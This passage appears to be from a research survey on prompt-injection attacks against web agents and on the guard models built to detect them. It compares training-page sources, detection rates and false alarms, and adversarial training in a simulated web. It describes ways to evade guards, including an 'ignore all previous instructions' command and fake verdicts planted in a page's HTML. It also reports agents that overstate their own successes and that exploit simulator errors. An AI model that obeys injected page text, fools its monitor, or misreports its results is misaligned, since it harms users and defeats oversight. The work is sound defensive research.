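The difference may come mostly from how the rates were calculated. Every recorded task had a barrier, but a third of the sandbox runs did not, and the sandbox rates appear to include those runs. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of 5.5% matches 37 violations in all 675 sandbox runs, but no whole number of violations in the 450 runs with a barrier would give that rate. If agents broke no rules in the runs without a barrier, the average for sandbox runs with one would be about 16.5%, close to the 17.7% on recorded pages.

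MiniMax 3.1 Flash broke rules in 28.7% of all sandbox runs and 42.1% of runs on recorded pages. It completed 99.1% of the unblocked sandbox tasks without a violation, so nearly all its sandbox violations must have occurred in blocked runs. It broke rules in about 43% of those, roughly the same rate as on recorded pages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke rules more often on recorded pages (31%) than in blocked sandbox runs (at most 16%). The tasks in the two sets also differ, so the comparison gives only weak evidence that real pages make agents less careful.

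When the researchers added the access rules and a checklist to the prompt, DeepSeek's success on blocked sandbox tasks rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and its violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. This suggests that some violations occurred because the model lacked information about the rules or didn't take them into account, and training could address both problems.

### Layout drift

Websites change their design, wording and content. Two people may see different versions on the same day, because companies test alternative designs on some visitors and adapt pages to different languages and screen sizes. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that such harmless variation can break agents that find a button by its place in the page's code.

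*WebForge* cites estimates that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, an old test collection, expired within one year and nearly half of the original tasks within two. These figures include tasks that failed because a page disappeared or the correct answer changed, so they overstate how quickly layouts change.

Layout drift could weaken an agent's resistance to prompt injection if the agent has learned to judge text by its position, such as by distrusting only the text below a forum post. If a redesign then moves a popular comment to the top of the page, the agent may treat it as an official notice. BrowseSafe's guard did worse when attacks appeared in unfamiliar places, but that experiment moved the attacks without redesigning the pages.

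*StressWeb* measures how layout changes affect task success. Moving and rotating elements lowered the share of checkpoints passed from 54% to 46%. Replacing single clicks with double clicks had a much larger effect, but live websites seldom make this change, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary redesigns. It mainly shows that the models kept trying what had worked elsewhere. The models also misjudged their own results, in the worst case reporting 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so a developer testing on live sites can't rely on the agent's own report.

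The double-click experiment also matters for resistance to prompt injection because one version of the site explains the new rule on the page, and the agent should follow that instruction. With the explanation, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of checkpoints instead of 28.9%, while GLM-4.6V hardly improved. An agent trained to disregard all instructions on a page would lose this benefit and would struggle on redesigned sites that explain how to use them. Training sets for resistance should therefore include such harmless notices, preferably in the same places as the injections.

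Training on many sites may prepare an agent for unfamiliar designs. Bai and colleagues cite the constant change of websites as one reason for their large and varied set of tasks on live sites, but they tested variation between sites rather than changes to one site over time. Testing drift directly would require running the same tasks and injections on versions of one site from different dates that differ only in design.

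### Which training pages have these features

The table compares the main kinds of training page. A world model predicts the next page from the current page and the agent's action, without running a website. The entries describe typical examples, and a developer can add some of the missing features.

| | Scripts | Clutter | Pop-ups | Logins | Layout drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templated pages | Absent: most are fixed HTML | Partial: distractors, but few long threads or real advertisements | Partial: a dialog can appear, but its buttons do nothing | Absent: there is no account behind the page | Partial: styles vary, but BrowseSafe has only eight |
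| Generated sites | Partial: controls work, but outside scripts are missing | Partial: advertisements are possible, but catalogues are small | Present where developers add them, as in *WebForge* | Partial: accounts and their data are invented | Partial: designs vary between sites but rarely over time |
| Replicas | Partial: functions work, but advertising and tracking scripts are missing | Partial: WebArena has real posts but no live advertising | Partial: the site's own dialogs may work, but consent banners are often missing | Partial: logins work, but without real private data or CAPTCHAs | Absent: the copy stays the same until somebody rebuilds it |
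| Captured pages | Absent in snapshots: the page no longer responds | Present: the snapshot keeps whatever was on the page | Partial: a banner may be visible, but the agent cannot close it | Absent in most: developers can seldom collect or share private pages | Absent: the page keeps its design from the day of capture |
| World models | Partial: the model predicts changes but runs no code | Partial: it can write clutter, but long pages cost more to generate | Partial: it can predict a dialog, but may not respond as a real one would | Partial: it can invent an account, but no database keeps the data consistent | Partial: it can vary designs, but does not know of later redesigns |

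## Guard models tested on pages from another source

Researchers can test a guard model on saved pages from any source. The most direct evidence on how well detection works on pages from a new source comes from WebAgentGuard and WARD, two guards built in 2026 by overlapping teams led from the National University of Singapore. WebAgentGuard was trained on pages written by GPT-5, while WARD was trained on captured pages of real websites and on simulated platforms.

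### WebAgentGuard's training pages

In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) used only synthetic pages because real websites limit access and give researchers little control. For each of 164 topics, such as car rentals or mental health, GPT-5 wrote 20 pages in styles picked at random from a list of 230, ranging from a law firm's site to "steampunk gears". GPT-5 also wrote a user request for each page.

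The researchers then removed scripts, styling and tag attributes, reasoning that agents do not perceive them directly. The guard reads the remaining text, a screenshot and the user's request. It therefore cannot detect attacks hidden in data attributes, where BrowseSafe's templates place many of their attacks, although an agent that works from raw HTML would read them.

The researchers made each injected page by inserting an instruction at a random point in the HTML of a harmless one. The instructions came from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests for training chatbots. A request to write a short poem, for instance, is not malicious, but it counts as an injection here because it is addressed to the model and unrelated to the page. A guard can score well on such pages by detecting out-of-place text, but the commenter in the camping-stove example tries to sound like part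 of the thread.

Training had two stages. In the first, the guard learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-5 had written for 1,921 pages. GPT-5 was given the correct answers but instructed to reason as if it didn't have them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning on another 3,454 pages rewarded the guard for correct answers in the required format. The guard runs alongside the agent. If it flags a page, the user must approve the agent's next action or the task ends.

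### How detection changed on other pages

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of the guard on 1,000 new pages from the same pipeline, half of them injected. They then placed pop-up attacks based on Zhang, Yu and Yang's design on top-ranked real websites. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision.

| Model | Recall, GPT-5 pages | False positives, GPT-5 pages | Recall, pop-ups on real sites | False positives, real sites |
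|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard 4B | 96.8% | 0.4% | 70.6% | about 7% |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | 98.4% | 0% | 90.2% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before training | 17.2% | 0% | 44.0% | about 1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 6.4% | 0% | 22.6% | under 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8% | 0% | 80.1% | 0% |

The smaller guard lost 26 points of recall and the larger one lost 8. GPT-4.1 and both untrained models found a larger share of the pop-ups than of the injections in GPT-5's pages, so harder test pages do not explain the loss. Most models treat a pop-up that urges the reader to click as suspicious, but not a stray request for a poem. Training had taught WebAgentGuard to catch such requests, and only part of that skill carried over to pop-ups. Even so, each guard did far better on the real sites than the model it was trained from.

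False alarms rose as well. Precision was about 90% for both guards, but roughly half of the test pages contained an attack. If only one page in 10,000 did, the larger guard would raise nearly 900 false alarms for every correct one. The rise may be because GPT-5's pages contain fewer of the sign-up offers and app banners that tell visitors to do something.

Two further tests used existing collections of attacks. VPI-Bench has 306 cases with misleading pop-ups, emails and messages. The larger guard caught 87.6% of them and the smaller one caught 86.0%. In EIA, which has 1,414 cases, the attacker adds a form field to a real page so that the agent types the user's personal details into it. The larger guard caught 93.7% of these attacks and the smaller one caught 95.7%. Neither collection includes harmless pages, so these tests could not measure false alarms.

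Reinforcement learning, which was meant to prepare the guards for unfamiliar pages, added little. On VPI-Bench, the larger guard caught 10 more of the 306 attacks with it than with imitation alone, and the smaller guard caught 3 more.

One failure that Chen and colleagues print shows that the training pages had too few attacks that fit the user's request. The user wanted affordable glasses, and the page steered the agent towards downloading a script that would supposedly find low prices. The guard reasoned that the script supported the user's request and let the page through. The training pages used random instructions from Alpaca, which would seldom fit a request so well.

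None of these figures measures recall on live websites, recall(L). The pop-up test used real sites, but with the researchers' own attacks. Because it changed both the page and the injection, we can't tell how much of the 26-point loss came from each.

### WARD's training pages

For *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with the most visited websites in 21 categories. An agent carried out five harmless tasks on each site, and the researchers saved the HTML and a screenshot at every step. They added injections to these pages as pop-ups, banners, alert boxes, notifications, badges, chat windows and footer text. An injection could be in the HTML, the screenshot or both.

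The researchers also built 20 simulated platforms for email, messaging, shopping, social media and collaborative work, where attacks appear as ordinary user content, such as a comment, a private message or a product description. Pages from 709 real web addresses and 10 of the platforms gave 177,585 training samples, about 33 times as many as WebAgentGuard had. They kept the remaining sites and platforms for later training and testing.

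For each attack in WARD, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a harmless text for the same page and the same kind of box. A pop-up might ask for the user's password in one sample and announce free delivery in the other, so a guard that flagged every pop-up would be wrong half the time. The paired pages that Zhang and colleagues use in *BrowseSafe++* are a weaker control for this, because the clean copy has nothing in the injection's place. The wording of WARD's texts may still reveal which ones are attacks, because Gemini wrote the two kinds from different prompts and may write at greater length or in a more official tone when it has an attack to disguise.

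### WARD's retest of other guards

Cao and colleagues compared WARD with 25 other models and guards. The next table shows recall for some of them on five sets of attacks. WARD's own test pages come from 50 real addresses and several platforms that were absent from training. The last three sets contain only attacked pages.

| | WARD's test pages | Pop-ups | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
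| *Where the attack is* | *HTML, screenshot or both* | *Screenshot only* | *HTML only* | *Screenshot or both* | *Both* |
| BrowseSafe | 19.4% | 0% | 94.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| WebAgentGuard 4B | 78.4% | 37.6% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | 85.2% | 76.1% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 99.6% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 93.1% | 100% |
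| WARD 0.8B | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WARD 2B | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

WARD's false-positive rate was about 1% on its own test pages and 0.2% or less in the pop-up test, so it did not reach these scores by flagging everything. It beat the other guards by a wide margin, but its lead over general models with no special training was much smaller. Its main advantage over those models is that it is smaller. The smaller WARD model has 0.8 billion parameters and checks a page in about two seconds on one GPU.

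BrowseSafe reads only text, which helps explain why it scored 19.4%, compared with 84.1% on its own templated pages. In the pop-up test, the attack appears only in the screenshot, so no text guard could find it. PromptArmor, which asks a general model to judge the text, flagged 88% of both the attacked and the harmless pages in that test, so its flags did not distinguish between them.

The same problem affects WARD's own test pages. If a third of their attacks are only in the screenshot, a text guard can catch at most 67% of them, and BrowseSafe caught about 29% of the attacks it could have read, which is still a large loss. Yet it caught 95% of the EIA attacks, all of which are in the HTML. Its recall on readable attacks therefore varies too much between attacks for a single number to describe its realism gap.

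WARD had a further advantage on its own test pages. The websites were new to it, but the attacks came from the same pipeline as its training attacks, with the same list of goals and the same kinds of box. BrowseSafe had a similar advantage on its own templates. The pop-up, EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP results are better evidence for WARD because its pipeline did not produce those attacks. But some of these sets are small. WASP contributes 84 attacks, so a guard that misses 3% of such attacks would still have about an 8% chance of catching them all. VPI-Bench is also not fully independent, because Tri Cao led the work on both it and WARD.

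### When two tests of the same guard disagree

The two teams share their leading researchers but report different results for WebAgentGuard on pop-ups. The smaller guard caught 70.6% in the first test and 37.6% in the second, while the larger one caught 90.2% and 76.1%.

Where the attacks appeared may explain this. In WebAgentGuard's training data, every injection appeared in both the text and the screenshot, so the guard could learn to rely on the text. Cao and colleagues put their pop-ups only in the screenshot. Chen and colleagues do not specify where theirs appeared, but their test was easier if the text contained them too. The pages probably differed as well, because the guard's false-positive rate was also lower in the second test, at 3–4% instead of 7–8%.

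The disagreement between tests is even larger for PromptGuard-2, which flagged 92.8% of the EIA pages in Chen and colleagues' test and 0.9% in Cao and colleagues'. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave detectors single pieces of text instead of whole pages, and PromptGuard-2 flagged every EIA attack that contained an explicit instruction and none of those that did not. A detector's score on a benchmark thus depends on how the tester splits and cleans the page, as well as on the attack.

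A single Reddit thread can contain hundreds of nested comments, which bury an injection in harmless text. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a detector that first extracts suspicious parts of the page, such as forms, pop-ups and comments, and then checks whether each part fits the rest. It beat the best existing detector by 12 points of accuracy. But it finds comments by the names that particular sites give them in their code, so somebody has to write new patterns for a forum that uses other names.

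### What accounts for the differences

WebAgentGuard, BrowseSafe and WARD differ in almost everything that could matter.

| | WebAgentGuard | BrowseSafe | WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pages | Written by GPT-5 | Templates with text from real sites | Captured pages and simulated platforms |
| Training samples | 5,375 | 11,039 | 177,585, before later stages |
| What the guard reads | Visible text and screenshot | HTML | Text and screenshot |
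| Attacks | Everyday instructions at random points | Eleven types, mostly aimed at sending data out | Six kinds of goal, written to suit the page |
| Harmless counterpart | The page without the instruction | Pages with distractors | The same box with harmless text |

WARD may do better because its pages are real, because it has more of them, or because its attacks are more varied. Comparing finished guards does not show which of these explains the difference.

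A detector can fail when only the attack style changes. Liu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on half of the attacks in WASP, and it caught 90% of the other half but nothing in the text of every other attack they tried. An image classifier they trained on EIA transferred better to some other attacks, but it flagged 11% of harmless screenshots.

To separate WARD's two sources of pages, Cao and colleagues trained one guard on the simulated platforms only, one on the captured pages only and one on both. None of the three went through the later stages of training.

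| Training pages | WARD's test pages | Pop-ups | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, simulated platforms | 95.3% | 81.2% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.8B, captured pages | 86.4% | 100% | 100% | 76.5% | 100% |
| 0.8B, both | 98.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 2B, simulated platforms | 96.8% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2B, captured pages | 87.9% | 100% | 100% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
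| 2B, both | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guards trained only on simulated platforms still caught 81–88% of the pop-ups on real websites and 88–91% of the EIA attacks. This is encouraging for synthetic pages, especially since these guards had seen no pop-up attacks in training. Guards trained on captured pages reached 100% recall on both sets, but they did worse than those trained on simulated platforms on VPI-Bench, where attacks also arrive as emails and messages, and on WARD's own test pages. Each guard did best on attacks that resembled those in its training data.

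The experiment leaves the main question open, because the two sources also differ in the kind of attack. The attacks on the captured pages are pop-ups and banners, while those on the platforms are users' posts and messages. The amount of data probably differed too, since the captured pages come from about 3,500 tasks and the platforms from 200. Cao and colleagues report only recall for these partial guards, so some may also have flagged more harmless pages. A cleaner test would put identical pop-ups on equal numbers of captured and simulated pages, train one guard on each set, and test both on a third party's attacks with harmless pages mixed in.

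WebAgentGuard also did worse on email and messaging pages, which does not show up in its average recall. Cao and colleagues ran it beside two agents on VPI-Bench. Attackers succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases on the shopping, booking and news pages, but in 5% to 13% on the messaging and email pages, depending on the agent and the size of the guard. GPT-5 had written training pages about email as a topic, rather than inboxes full of plausible requests. No attack succeeded with WARD, which had trained on simulated inboxes.

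### Attacks aimed at the guard

A guard reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can write instructions for the guard too. Chen and colleagues tested this on WebAgentGuard by adding a command to ignore all previous instructions and answer "negative", the guard's label for a clean page. The guard's recall mostly rose, reaching 100% on VPI-Bench, apparently because the command itself looked like an attack.

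Cao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by inserting a finished verdict into the HTML instead of an order. The verdict was written in the guard's own output format, with reasoning and the label for a clean page. It reduced the smaller WebAgentGuard's recall on the EIA attacks from 95.5% to 46.8%, and the larger one's from 84.7% to 26.8%. The guard's apparent resistance in the first test had depended on that test's one obvious phrasing.

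WARD was just as vulnerable before it was trained against such attacks. The larger model's recall on EIA dropped from 100% to 40.4%. The researchers then trained it on 10,500 attacked pages that also contained text addressed to the guard, and an equal number of harmless pages. Recall returned to 100% in every setting they tried, including against the fake verdicts, which were not in the training data.

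In the last stage of training, Gemini 3 Flash acted as an adaptive attacker. It had access to the guard's reasoning, kept a record of what had worked on each site, and had five attempts at each page. Gemini 3 Flash also filtered out attacks too weak to mislead an agent. The guard then trained on the remaining attacks that it had failed to detect. With ten attempts on unfamiliar sites, the attacker's success rate per page fell from 28.8% to 5.6% for the smaller WARD model and from 21.9% to 3.1% for the larger. This test used the same attacker model and method as training, so a different attacker might do better.

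Cao and colleagues also tested WARD on PIArena, which uses ordinary documents and code instead of web pages. GPT-5.1 rewrote the injections over several generations. About 3% of the 1,700 attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 46% against the detector DataSentinel and 92% against PromptArmor. This is good evidence that WARD learned more than the look of the pop-ups it was trained on. But the researchers do not report how many harmless documents WARD flagged, and a guard that flagged all unfamiliar text would also have scored well.

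One attack got past WARD without giving the agent any instructions. The user had asked for the first ten used city bikes under €200 in Berlin on Kleinanzeigen, a classified-ads site. The attacker added a "Smart Search" box listing ten invented bikes in the format the user wanted. Many real sites show similar boxes, and Cao and colleagues expect that a guard strict enough to flag this box would also flag many helpful features on ordinary pages.

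### From false alarms per step to lost tasks

A guard checks every page that the agent sees, so small error rates add up over a task. Cao and colleagues measured this on about 800 harmless WebArena tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o. The larger WebAgentGuard raised a false alarm at 13.1% of steps, and the smaller WARD model at 0.26%. If the alarms at different steps were independent, the chance of at least one in a task of n steps would be

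1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the rate per step. For a task of 20 steps this gives 94% for WebAgentGuard and 5% for WARD. Yet the share of tasks that the agent completed fell by only 7.9 points with WebAgentGuard and 0.4 points with WARD.

Part of the difference comes from task length. The agent took 7,605 steps over 802 tasks, or about 9.5 per task. At that length, the formula predicts an alarm in 74% of tasks for WebAgentGuard and 2.4% for WARD.

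The agent's low success rate explains most of the rest. An alarm can reduce the number of completed tasks only if it interrupts one the agent would otherwise have completed, and GPT-4o agents fail at most WebArena tasks. In the *WAREX* experiments, they completed 12.4%. If the agent here was about as good and every alarm ended its task, WebAgentGuard would lower the completion rate by 74% of 12.4%, or 9.1 points, and WARD would lower it by 0.3 points. Both predictions are close to the measured losses.

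Assuming that alarms are independent is also unrealistic, because an agent often stays on one page for several steps, and a page that triggers the guard once will probably do so again. The larger WebAgentGuard flagged 4.6% of steps on the Wikipedia copy but 19.6% on the forum. In the extreme case where it flagged every step of some tasks and none of the others, its alarms would affect about 13% of tasks instead of 74%. Successful runs may also be shorter than failed ones, which would give the guard fewer chances to interrupt them.

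A better agent could therefore lose much more than the small loss measured here. An agent that could complete 80% of the tasks would lose up to 59 points to the same guard if the alarms were independent and each one ended the task. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.5 points at nearly the same alarm rate, perhaps because it would have completed more tasks without the guard. In the *BrowseSafe++* sandbox, where an agent completes 97.9% of clean tasks without a guard, Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 6.6 points with BrowseSafe-Guard, nearly as large as the guard's false-positive rate of 6.9%.

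False alarms also add up when a page is checked in parts, as BrowseSafe does with long pages. In Liu and colleagues' test of several text detectors, 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports triggered at least one. With an average of 6.7 such texts per page, the detectors would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

A detector with a low false-positive rate on one kind of text can have a high one on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that a detector from ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions; a typical one was a password confirmation. Shire and Kim also found that changing only the format around a prompt, for instance by wrapping it in JSON, mainly increased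 false alarms. The detectors had learned to associate certain formats with attacks.

Chen and colleagues recovered some of the lost tasks on WebArena's shop and map sites by letting the agent continue after the user confirmed once that a flagged page was harmless. This assumes that the user always judges correctly, but someone who has dismissed a false alarm in most tasks may dismiss a true one too.

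A guard can also check what the agent is about to do instead of everything it reads. DeAction, described in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), compares each proposed action with the user's intent before the agent carries it out. An injection that the agent ignores would then cause no interruption. This kind of guard is slower because it has to wait for the agent's decision, while WebAgentGuard and WARD can read the page at the same time as the agent.

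## Agents trained inside a predicted web

Agents need training pages that respond to their clicks, and a world model can supply them by predicting each page. In October 2026, Hashmi and colleagues used a world model in a system called AdvSim2Real to train an agent against an attacker that was also learning. They also tested some of their agents in a real browser, but not the ones trained on injections.

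### How prediction replaces a website

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained the world model that AdvSim2Real uses. It is a language model that writes the next page from everything that has happened so far:

next page = W(request; page 0, action 0, …, page t, action t)

The predicted pages are usually accessibility trees. If the agent clicks "Submit" on a refund form, the model generates a plausible confirmation page, even though no program has processed a refund. A developer can therefore train an agent on any form that can be described in text, without writing the code a generated site needs.

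The developer can also tell the model what the next page should contain. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a set of world models from Alibaba, uses such instructions to make a simulated computer run out of disk space during an installation. AdvSim2Real uses them to insert injections, which the world model writes in the style of the surrounding page.

Xiao and colleagues trained WebWorld on about a million records of browsing on the open web, many of them from crawlers that clicked and typed at random. They dropped every step in which an action changed nothing, for instance because a page had failed to load. They also dropped websites that contained banned keywords or scored below average for quality. The training data therefore contained few broken buttons, and probably few of the low-quality sites where scams are common.

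Its predictions are good but imperfect. GPT-4o rated the 14-billion-parameter version 70.7 out of 100 for correctly predicting the effect of an action. When GPT-4o compared a predicted page with the real one, it judged the predicted page more realistic 44.7% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the predictions are too optimistic and tend to favour whatever the agent was trying to do. *Memphis* (2026), a case study in which a language model simulates a city's shops and workers, describes the same tendency. The simulation's developers corrected this by matching the rate of setbacks to their real-world counts. Someone building a predicted web could do the same with failed page loads.

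### Skills learned from predicted pages

In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent partly on predicted pages and tested it on 13 live websites. Its average success rate across the sites rose from 28.5% to 35.4%. But half of the training runs were recordings of successful browsing, and agents trained only on predicted pages tended to do worse than the agent they started from.

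One reason is that errors build up. The world model in *DynaWeb* predicted small changes to a page almost perfectly, but 36% of actions led to a whole new page, and about 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. If the errors are independent, about 20% of five-step runs and 38% of 11-step runs will contain at least one completely wrong page. Ding and colleagues got the best results with runs of four or five steps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, calls a related problem "hallucination drift": an agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data, and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment.

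The agent can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained agents in a predicted version of WebShop and replayed their actions in the actual program. False successes, purchases that the world model accepted but WebShop did not, rose from 37 of 1,024 runs after 30 rounds of training to 131 after 75 rounds, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. After 120 rounds, the agent succeeded on 51.5% of test tasks in WebShop, compared with 65.0% for one trained in WebShop itself.

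Agents that began in WebShop and then trained on a mixture of the two sources reached 64.5% to 68.5% after 150 rounds, while training only in WebShop gave 63.5%. AdvSim2Real has no such check against working software during training.

### Training tasks and attacks that adapt to the agent

AdvSim2Real trains three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model: one to write tasks, one to write injections, and one to act as the web agent. Two other models stay fixed during training. WebWorld-14B predicts the pages, and Qwen3.8-27B judges whether each run completed the user's task. DMAST and several other systems also train an attacker and an agent together, but on a fixed set of tasks in environments that execute the agent's actions.

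The first stage contains no attacks. The task writer invents a goal and a starting page, and the agent attempts each task several times. The task writer earns the most for tasks that the agent completes half of the time:

task reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| − λ × n / N, or 0 if this is negative

Here p is the share of attempts that the judge accepts, N is the number of valid tasks in the batch, and n is the number of those tasks with wording similar to the given task's, including the task itself. λ is the weight of the penalty for repetition. The agent then trains on a fresh batch of tasks. As in *InfiniteWeb*, it learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns most from tasks of medium difficulty.

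In the second stage, the task writer stops learning and the adversary starts. Each of the three rounds works as follows:

1. The agent attempts new tasks without attacks. The system keeps the tasks that it completes at least half of the time and saves several clean runs of each.
2. The adversary reads the goal and the first page, then proposes an injection and the step at which it should appear.
3. The system replays each saved run up to that step, asks the world model to add the injection to the next page, and lets the agent continue.
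4. The adversary earns a reward when a run that succeeded without the injection fails with it.
5. The agent trains on a mixture of about half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks.

The adversary's reward is

adversary reward = F / G − μ × (m − 1) / M

where G is the number of clean runs that succeeded and F is the number of those that fail once the injection is visible. M is the number of valid injections proposed for comparison, m is the number with similar wording, and μ is the weight of the penalty. An adversary that earned a reward for every failure would profit from tasks that the agent fails anyway.

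Suppose the task is to fill in a refund form and the agent succeeds in four of six attempts. Then p is 0.67, and the first part of the task reward is 1 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.67. If 3 of the 150 tasks in the batch have similar wording and λ is 1, the penalty is 0.02 and the reward is 0.65. If the agent had succeeded all six times, the reward would be zero.

In the second stage, the agent makes six new clean runs of this task, and four succeed. The adversary proposes a notice saying that refunds are on hold and the user must click "Reset all". With the injection, three of the four runs fail, but the world model leaves the notice out of one of those three. F is 2 and G is 4, so the adversary earns 0.5 if none of its other proposals is similar.

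The agent receives +1 for completing the task under attack and −1 for failing, or 0 if it fails without taking a target action the adversary named. An agent that stopped at the first suspicious notice would thus do better than one that obeyed, but worse than one that completed the task.

### Results in the simulator

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agents on 150 form-filling tasks, such as choosing the cheapest product that meets every condition or correcting a customer's billing details. Fifty of the tasks are close variants of eight others. Each form has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that it must never click.

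The attackers were the three adversaries saved during training and Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in it. They could see the current page and the agent's next action, and could inject once per run, after the first page. The simulator columns show the share of runs that the judge accepted, and the browser columns show the share that passed a stricter check by a program.

| Agent | Simulator, no attack | Simulator, learned adversaries | Simulator, Kimi-K3 | Browser, no attack | Browser, attacked |
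|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% | 25.6% | not tested |
| After the first stage | 79.3% | 54.3% | not tested | 44.4% | not tested |
| After both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Second stage only | 76.7% | 57.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The full training raised completion by 6.4 points without attacks and by 9.4 points under the learned adversaries. The larger Qwen3.5-9B, without this training, scored 78.2% and 57.0% in the same two conditions.

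Under Kimi-K3's attacks, the trained agent's completion rate was 7.7 points higher than the untrained agent's, a relative gain of about a third, but it still failed more than two thirds of the tasks. The attacks lowered the untrained agent's score by 51.9 points and the trained agent's by 50.6. The untrained agent kept 31% of its clean score under attack, and the trained agent 38%. Most of the damage therefore remained, and how much resistance improved depends on which comparison is used.

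Some of the gain against Kimi-K3 may come from ordinary skill at finishing tasks. The untrained agent used all 12 actions without producing a final report in 28.3% of these runs, compared with 15.4% for the fully trained agent. This is not proof, because an injection can also cause an agent to get stuck. Testing the first-stage agent against Kimi-K3 would have helped separate skill from resistance, but Hashmi and colleagues did not do this.

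The judge decides only whether the agent completed the user's task, so none of these figures is an attack success rate. Hashmi and colleagues also did not check whether each task was still possible after the injection. In 13.4% of the cases where the agent succeeded without the injection but failed with it, the agent took the same actions both times and only its final message differed. In one example, the world model returned a "Submission blocked" notice when the agent clicked "Submit", and the agent reported this to the user. The agent failed the task but did nothing else the attacker wanted.

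### The test in a real browser

For the browser test, Hashmi and colleagues turned the 150 starting pages into HTML and opened them in Chromium. The forms worked as ordinary web forms, with no predicted pages. A program checked the submitted values, the protected fields and the forbidden buttons. It also checked whether the agent had reviewed the form first when the task required it.

Strict success rose from 25.6% before training to 44.4% after the first stage, and the share of fields with the correct value rose from 52.5% to 73.2%. The agent had trained only on pages predicted by a world model, so this is good evidence that task skill can carry over to working forms. Much of the improvement came from submitting the form more often. The share of runs in which the agent never submitted it fell from 16.2% to 2.0%, while the share in which it submitted a form with a wrong value fell only from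 58.0% to 50.7%.

This test does not show that resistance to injection carries over. Hashmi and colleagues did not run the injection-trained agents in the browser or plant injections there for any agent. The pages were the researchers' own forms rather than public websites, so they had no advertisements, comment threads, cookie banners or real accounts. Only the non-adversarial part of AdvSim2Real has been tested for transfer, although the name suggests adversarial training that transfers to reality.

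### Where the simulator is wrong

The browser test also shows how reliable the simulator's results are. Each agent attempted every task three times in each environment, giving 450 pairs of runs.

| Result of the pair | Before training | After the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 23.1% | 42.9% |
| Success only in the simulator | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| Success only in the browser | 2.4% | 1.6% |
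| Failure in both | 22.7% | 19.1% |

Before training, 69% of the agent's successes in the simulator (51.8 out of 74.9) had no matching success in the browser. After the first stage of training, the figure was 46%. The agent had become more reliable on real forms, but simulator results still overstated its ability. On tasks that involve choosing the cheapest item that meets every condition, the judge accepted 40% to 58% of simulator runs, while none of the 60 browser runs passed at any stage of training.

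*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies such gaps by whether they occur in actions, observations, transitions between states, or rewards. AdvSim2Real has problems in all four.

The world model accepts some malformed actions that the browser rejects. For example, the untrained agent often added a stray "press_enter" to the command for filling in a field. The browser rejected at least one action in 132 of the untrained agent's 450 browser runs, and in 67 after the first stage. At most 2.9% of runs failed for this reason alone.

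The predicted pages can also show a value that the agent never entered, because the world model generates plausible form contents instead of recording what was typed. Since the model tends to predict success, that value may well be the correct answer, and the judge then sees a page on which the task appears complete.

The judge also makes mistakes. In one training task it accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct answer was 21,042. In another it accepted all six attempts, although none had the correct total of 446.04. By the reasoning of Mao and colleagues, accepting every attempt does less harm to the agent's training, because six identical rewards give the agent nothing to compare. However, it wrongly signals to the task writer that the task is too easy.

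Grading explains only a small part of the difference. The same judge accepted 79.3% of the first-stage agent's runs in the simulator and 49.8% in the browser, where its acceptance rate was about 5 points higher than the strict check's. The other 30 or so points come from differences between the two environments, including predicted pages that mislead the judge.

Attacks add another source of error because the world model softens or drops implausible requests, such as one to remove the whole site. Hashmi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it limits attacks to what a page's author could plausibly publish. But a real forum displays a stranger's comment word for word, however odd it is. The world model can also remove a button needed for the task when it adds the notice.

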